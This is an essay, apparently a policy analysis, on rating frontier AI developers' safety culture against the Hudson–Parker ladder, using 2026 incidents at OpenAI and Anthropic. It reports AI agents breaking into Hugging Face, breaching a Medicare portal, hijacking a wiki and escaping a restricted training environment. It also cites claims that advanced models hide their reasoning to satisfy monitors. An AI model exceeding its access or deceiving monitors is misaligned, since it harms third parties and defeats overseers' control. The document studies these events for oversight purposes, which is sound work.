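- **Tone from the top.** Whether leaders commit to managing risk. xAI scores 50 per cent, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security".
- **Risk culture.** Whether the company makes attention to risk part of daily work. NVIDIA leads with 75 per cent for promising safety drills and interviews with its engineers, although it scores only 16 per cent overall.
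- **Speak-up culture.** Whether staff can report breaches safely. Anthropic and G42 score 90 per cent, xAI 75 and OpenAI 25.

These criteria measure only the values a company professes. Any company, including one at the pathological stage, can write that it takes safety seriously.

The two ratings also differ on which developers best protect employees. SaferAI puts xAI far ahead of OpenAI on speak-up culture, while the Future of Life Institute gives xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI's 5.4. The main reason is probably that the two organizations assessed different documents. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation, so a rating based only on the framework would miss the promise made in the policy itself. The institute gives the policy full marks on that point.

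Agreement between the ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers chose the grades.

SaferAI's four scorers did not work independently either. One scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. The other two reviewed the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This should catch mistakes, but as with NEN's pairs of auditors, it can't show whether a second team would reach the same scores. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the ratings. It discloses this, but an outside scorer for G42 would have been better.

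### What an assessor of culture would still need to know

Parker, Lawrie and Hudson's 18 dimensions describe what people do at work. The table compares some of these dimensions with the nearest evidence in the two ratings.

| Dimension of the ladder | Nearest evidence in the ratings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating incidents | Public incidents and the company's response | What staff do about near misses that never become public |
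| Audits | Promises of internal or outside audits | What managers change after a bad audit |
| Contractors | Outside testers' access and independence | Whether the company listens when a tester finds a problem |
| Training | Promised courses, such as security training | Whether staff learn anything useful from them |
| Status of safety staff | Named risk officers and committees | Whether they have ever delayed a release |
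| Safety and profit | Legal structure and promises to pause | What managers choose when a test result threatens a launch date |
| Communication | Whistleblowing channels | How managers respond to bad news in an ordinary meeting |

The ratings have little or nothing on several other dimensions: what the company rewards, whom managers blame for accidents, how safety meetings feel, whether colleagues look out for one another and what staff think procedures are for.

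The most important gap in these ratings is how managers respond to bad news. Whistleblowing rules matter when ordinary communication has failed. Suppose testers at two companies each tell a manager that a model's safeguards are easy to get round. One manager thanks the tester and delays the release, so nobody needs the whistleblowing channel. The other tells the tester to stop being negative, and the tester may still not use the channel, because the problem seems too small or a complaint too risky. The two companies could have the same whistleblowing policy and the same score.

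High marks therefore show mainly that a company has written systems, a feature of the ladder's calculative stage. They can't distinguish a calculative company from a generative one, which might even score lower because Hudson expects it to rely less on paperwork.

### The case for scoring documents

Raters have good reasons to start with documents. The companies' frameworks are all public and cover similar subjects. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can point to the sentence it believes SaferAI misread. SaferAI stopped counting research papers and reports on individual models partly because large companies publish more of them, which could have raised their scores.

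Written promises also give outsiders something to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Changes to written promises are also easy to track. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments and dropped a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. A rater who interviewed staff once every few years could easily miss such changes. SaferAI accepts, however, that a company may simplify a document without changing what its staff do.

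MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that gaps in the published frameworks reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans. This is convincing where a company would gain by publishing a good answer, such as how it would control a model that tries to deceive its testers. It is less convincing for details a company might withhold because they could expose it to lawsuits or help an attacker.

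SaferAI admits that a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. SaferAI also scores whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. Ratings may also encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation, much as software firms pursued higher maturity levels. Companies outside the five leading developers have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have good ideas, or they may find bold promises easier to make because nobody presses them to deliver.

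Scores also depend heavily on the criteria used. *AI Safety Policies*, an early assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Google DeepMind 75 per cent and Meta 48. SaferAI gives them 20 and 21. AI Lab Watch, which also counted other evidence such as safety research, gave them 20 and 5. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' policies without scoring them, and may be more useful to readers who want to know only what the policies contain.

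Mistral, which came last in the 2026 Index, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run a model themselves and add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model, but Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy whatever it does with its weights. It also promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and, according to SaferAI, has not done so. The Index gives open weights some credit because they let outside researchers study a model closely.

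Chinese companies have a stronger complaint about these ratings. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that they work under binding government rules and have less reason to publish voluntary promises, so it gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Even with the guide, reviewers have no way to assess the internal strategy for extreme risks that Z.ai told the institute it has. A low grade may therefore reflect a habit of not publishing rather than indifference to safety.

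The institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document. It could reduce this problem by asking every company for the results of the staff survey that the institute describes as good evidence, and by publicly naming the companies that refuse.

### Why a model's behaviour does not reveal its maker's culture

Four of the Index's indicators are benchmarks, on which researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts and score its answers. Benchmarks test the model directly instead of relying on documents, but a model's safe performance does not certify the company that developed it. The Index's overall scores also do not certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

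Suppose a tester at each of two developers finds that the developer's model gives dangerous medical advice in Welsh. Managers at one developer delay the release and fix the fault, while managers at the other release the model on time and move the tester to a different team. The two models may still get identical scores on a benchmark that contains only English questions.

A company may also score well because it trained its model on questions like those in the benchmark, which requires skilled engineers but not an open culture. A bad score may reflect an unsolved technical problem that the company's own staff were the first to report. In the 2026 Index, Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than reviewers expected but got an F for how it assesses risks.

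Benchmarks also don't measure decisions that companies make before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Later tests of the model could not reveal that order of events.

Assessors can learn more about a company's culture from model tests when they can compare the results with what the company knew. If testers report a fault and it reappears in the next three models, something may be wrong with how the company learns, or the fault may be very hard to fix. The people who worked on it would know whether their managers gave them time to try.

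## Can AI developers be placed on the ladder?

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own for a long time, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports revealed more about how the company handles safety than its published policies had. Anthropic revealed less, but enough for a partial comparison with OpenAI.

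Five dimensions, adapted from the 18 on the Hudson–Parker ladder, suit the public evidence available: response to incidents, disclosure, reception of bad news, the priority of safety relative to schedule, and outside checks. The placements are based on public sources, without interviews, so they are more useful for testing the method than for judging the companies.

### Response to incidents

After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the network access and permissions of its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On 20 September, another model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October.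 According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a control for stopping the model had failed.

OpenAI had addressed both failures by November. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This looks reactive, because each set of changes followed a failure, and OpenAI's August changes did not prevent the September failure. A proactive company would already have had basic security controls in place, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think such controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

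On the other hand, the November plan covers more than the last failure. OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before release. Looking for weaknesses in the containment before a model exploits them is proactive. The timing of the new controls can't show whether OpenAI's approach is proactive overall, because almost any improvement made in late 2026 would have followed some incident. An assessor would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had proposed offline training before July, and how managers replied.

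### Disclosure

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Under a procedure announced in September, any employee can flag a case, and staff can take it to senior leaders if managers overrule them. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, so OpenAI was taking this step voluntarily. A procedure that sets different deadlines for different kinds of case is typical of the calculative stage.

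OpenAI told some of those affected very late. One of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Forlini adds that OpenAI rated two of the cases it published in October "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

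A company may report a breach late because its monitoring is poor or because its managers are not open. If it finds a June breach in September and reports it at once, the delay reflects poor monitoring, and its managers may still be quite open. Waiting until September to report a breach it found in June would show that its monitoring works but its managers are not open. OpenAI spent the autumn reviewing its agents' past activity, so some old cases probably came out late because staff had only just looked for them.

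That excuse does not apply to every case. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that the company reportedly knew about this for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had. A company that admits to an incident only after others have found it is behaving pathologically, at least on that occasion.

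The new deadlines might not have helped Australia either. Complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track, for which OpenAI has announced no fixed limit. Publishing the details of a break-in could help an attacker before the victim has repaired the fault, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim privately.

### Reception of bad news

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says the company gave a reason only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated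 with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI's reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted this access for recruiting and then failed to remove it on request. In a joint letter, the three wrote that how OpenAI was discussing the firings had made current employees "afraid to speak" up.

If the three fired researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished them for working with outside investigators, which is close to Westrum's description of a pathological culture. OpenAI denies this and told NPR that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside group. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that they deny wrongdoing. NPR's *Fired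 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a research leader telling staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The firings are weak evidence about OpenAI's culture if the company's account is right, because a generative company might also dismiss people who leaked its designs.

OpenAI has not published the specifics, so outsiders can't tell which of the two accounts is right. But even if the firings were justified, they could discourage colleagues from raising concerns. A tester who finds a fault and wants to mention it to an outside evaluator may decide that silence is safer, because the tester doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff which kinds of information they may share, and with whom.

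Evidence about Anthropic is also mixed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Several employees of frontier AI companies thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

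People who take their doubts to a journalist may have given up on their managers, which would suggest a reactive company or worse. But Mills also describes a debate inside both companies about whether to train new models at all, which a pathological company would be unlikely to tolerate. Journalists probably also hear more from worried staff than from contented ones. According to NPR, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development by July, so staff were not generally too frightened to speak before the firings. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that has changed.

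### Safety against schedule

Anthropic provides the clearest example of proactive behaviour. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main phase of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, which makes it proactive rather than reactive.

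The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the delay will achieve much. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

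Both could be right, because they are measuring different things. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it while barely slowing the field. The lost lead matters more for judging the company's culture, because it shows what managers will give up, but the effect on the field matters more for everyone else. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. This may do more to slow the field. Lifland estimates that keeping it up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, because the wait applies to each new model.

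A sceptic could answer that the delay was good publicity. Anthropic's chief executive explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits choose the company for its responsible practices, so it has something to gain from announcing a delay. Outsiders also can't check whether the training run would have started on time anyway. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would be a lot to give up for publicity.

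OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, which suggests the reactive stage. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August decisions to both the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might cross its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Slowing down because of what a model might do is proactive. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. To find out which motive mattered more, an assessor would have to ask the people who made the decision.

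### Outside checks

After the break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its internal records for six days. The two groups called the investigation "brief" in their report, and critics complained that OpenAI had given the investigators too little time and access. Letting investigators in briefly after an accident suggests a company at the reactive stage. But a company that cared only about its reputation would probably not have let them in, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators more access. The fired researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but the company says it remains committed to outside evaluation.

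Anthropic had made a similar promise before OpenAI. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee who are supposed to judge whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described. This looks proactive because no law required it, but both companies were also under pressure from regulators. Nolan reports that by early October the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at both companies, and California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. A company may invite evaluators partly to avoid stricter rules. The invitation will be better evidence of safety culture once an evaluator has found a serious problem and managers have acted on it.

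### One company at several stages

The table gives two readings of the evidence on OpenAI.

| Dimension | Less favourable reading | More favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Response to incidents | Reactive: new controls followed each failure | Proactive: models continually test the containment |
| Disclosure | Pathological: it disclosed one case only after outsiders had | Calculative: it has a procedure with deadlines |
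| Reception of bad news | Pathological: it fired staff for talking to evaluators | Calculative: it fired staff for breaking rules, and any employee can flag an incident |
| Safety against schedule | Reactive: it paused after incidents | Proactive: it slowed down partly because of what Astra might do |
| Outside checks | Reactive: it gave investigators six days | Calculative: it has promised continuing access |

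With the stages numbered from 1 to 5, the less favourable readings for OpenAI average 1.6 and the more favourable ones 3.4. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on all the published facts and still give the company ratings almost two stages apart. Even if they agreed on every reading, OpenAI would be at different stages on different dimensions, as Hudson's footprint allows.

OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence against it by publishing the 19 cases and opening its records to METR. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its agents got out of test environments, but far fewer details of its response are public. Marking companies down for the problems they reveal gives them a reason to withhold information.

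There is little comparable evidence on other developers, and not enough to place any of the five discussed here on most of the dimensions. xAI's weakened commitments and missing safety report count against it on disclosure and schedule, and Meta's legal dispute with a former director is some evidence of how it receives bad news. The lack of reported retaliation at DeepSeek and Z.ai reveals little. Google DeepMind has not had a public crisis that exposed its internal decisions the way OpenAI's did.

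Ignoring missing scores would favour the least open companies. Suppose a developer discloses evidence on only two of the five dimensions, and both are rated calculative. Its average would be 3, well above OpenAI's less favourable score. But if each missing score could be anything from 1 to 5, its true average could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.2, and an honest rater would publish that range.

### Does the ladder fit the work?

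The ladder's descriptions of how managers treat people need little rewriting for an AI company. Refinery managers face similar decisions, such as whether to delay work that isn't ready, how to treat an employee who talks to an inspector, and when to tell the neighbours about a leak. NASA's shuttle managers also faced pressure to keep to a schedule. The care home version of the Manchester framework shows that the five stages can apply to a very different workplace if someone rewrites the details.

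Amodei's view of the risk also supports using the ladder. He argues that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If so, a developer's culture matters a great deal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

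Fleming's offshore model required that technical failures not be the cause of most of a company's accidents. It is unclear whether AI developers meet this condition. Mills reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, so even a company with an excellent culture has none to apply. OpenAI's Chen attributed the incidents to inadequate security controls and to models that had advanced faster than expected. Better management could have fixed the first cause, but probably not all of the second.

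The hazard also changes with each model. Refinery staff can learn over ten years which valves tend to stick, but an AI developer's staff may have to find new hazards in every generation of models, and their records of the last one may mislead them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives this kind of complexity as a reason why it is hard to make a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Models, unlike valves, may also behave differently under observation. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version that satisfies the monitors.

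This is a problem for Hudson's argument that each stage teaches skills a company needs at the next. Knowing how to investigate an incident or listen to a worried colleague should remain useful, but knowledge of which hazards matter may not.

Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, probably with an international agreement, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. A six-week delay is a sensible precaution if Amodei is right, but far too little if Lifland is. Assessors who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about what counts as proactive, however carefully they do the interviews.

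The people at risk are also different. An oil worker who reports a loose railing may be preventing their own fall. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved, most of the known harm fell on outsiders, and the company alerted more than 100 organisations. OpenAI's staff face less personal danger, so the Bradley Curve, which describes workers looking after themselves and then one another, fits them poorly. The hospital version of the Manchester framework is a better starting point because its stages already cover honesty with patients. An AI version could cover honesty with people and organisations outside the company.

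Finally, frontier AI developers have no long accident record for testing the stages. The 19 published cases come from one company and mostly from two months. This lack of data may be easier to fix than it was in the oil industry, because computer systems can record what agents do. If developers shared those records, researchers could count failures without relying on staff to report them. They would still have to show that small failures predict large ones.

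The ladder seems a reasonable guide to questions about people, such as what happens to a tester who reports bad news, but it is much weaker on questions about the hazard, such as whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

### What a sound assessment would need

Assessors should hold confidential interviews with employees chosen at random from every team, and with contractors and former employees. The company should promise in writing that answering the assessors' questions doesn't break its rules, and list anything staff may not share. Without that promise, the October firings would give OpenAI's staff an obvious reason to say little.

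A short anonymous survey should accompany the interviews. Suppose 100 random OpenAI employees had been asked whether they felt able to raise concerns before the company fired the three employees, and another 100 had been asked afterwards. If the share who did not feel able had risen from 10 to 25 per cent, the survey would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. That result would have been far more useful than the public argument about why the three were fired.

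Assessors need internal incident logs that cover near misses as well as published cases, and that record when each incident happened, when staff noticed it, when managers heard and when the company told those affected. In an invented case, an agent enters another organisation's system. An engineer notices after 7 days, a manager hears 2 days later, and the company takes another 95 days to tell the other organisation. This company should look at why its managers waited before it buys a better monitoring system. Public reports often give only the first and last of these dates.

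The assessors should also read requests that managers refused. If an engineer asked for stricter containment and a manager said it would take too long, the refusal is better evidence of the culture than the controls the company adopted after an accident.

Two teams, chosen by someone other than the company, should rate each company independently. Where possible, each team should also rate written cases from several developers with the names removed, because most people in the field already have opinions about OpenAI and Anthropic that could easily affect how they interpret a firing or a delay.

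Hudson allows at least two years for people to change their habits, but OpenAI changed its safety controls or procedures several times between August and November 2026. Assessors who visited every six months could see whether the new procedures had become routine. At least one visit should coincide with a decision to train or release a model, so that the assessors can see what managers do when a worrying test result could delay the training or release.

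Embedded evaluators could do much of this, since they already have access to a company's staff and systems. Amodei describes their job as checking safety practices and risk controls. Someone would have to add questions about blame and fear to those checks, and make sure evaluators don't lose access for reporting unwelcome answers.

### What the new state laws would supply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports should give regulators reliable dates for the most serious incidents, but not for the near misses or refused requests that companies log internally. Companies have begun to fit their policies to the laws. In May, OpenAI (2026)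 published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's requirements and the EU's code of practice.

Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits would provide outside raters and regular visits. How much the auditors learn about culture will depend on what they examine. If they check only that a company follows its published framework, they could pass a company whose testers are afraid to report what they find.

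The laws help least with confidential interviews. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect the second group. That limit is sensible because a company must be able to stop employees from giving its designs to anyone they choose. But it means that an employee who speaks frankly to a private assessor may have no legal protection. A state that requires audits could solve this by protecting what staff tell the official auditor, without changing the rules on other disclosures.
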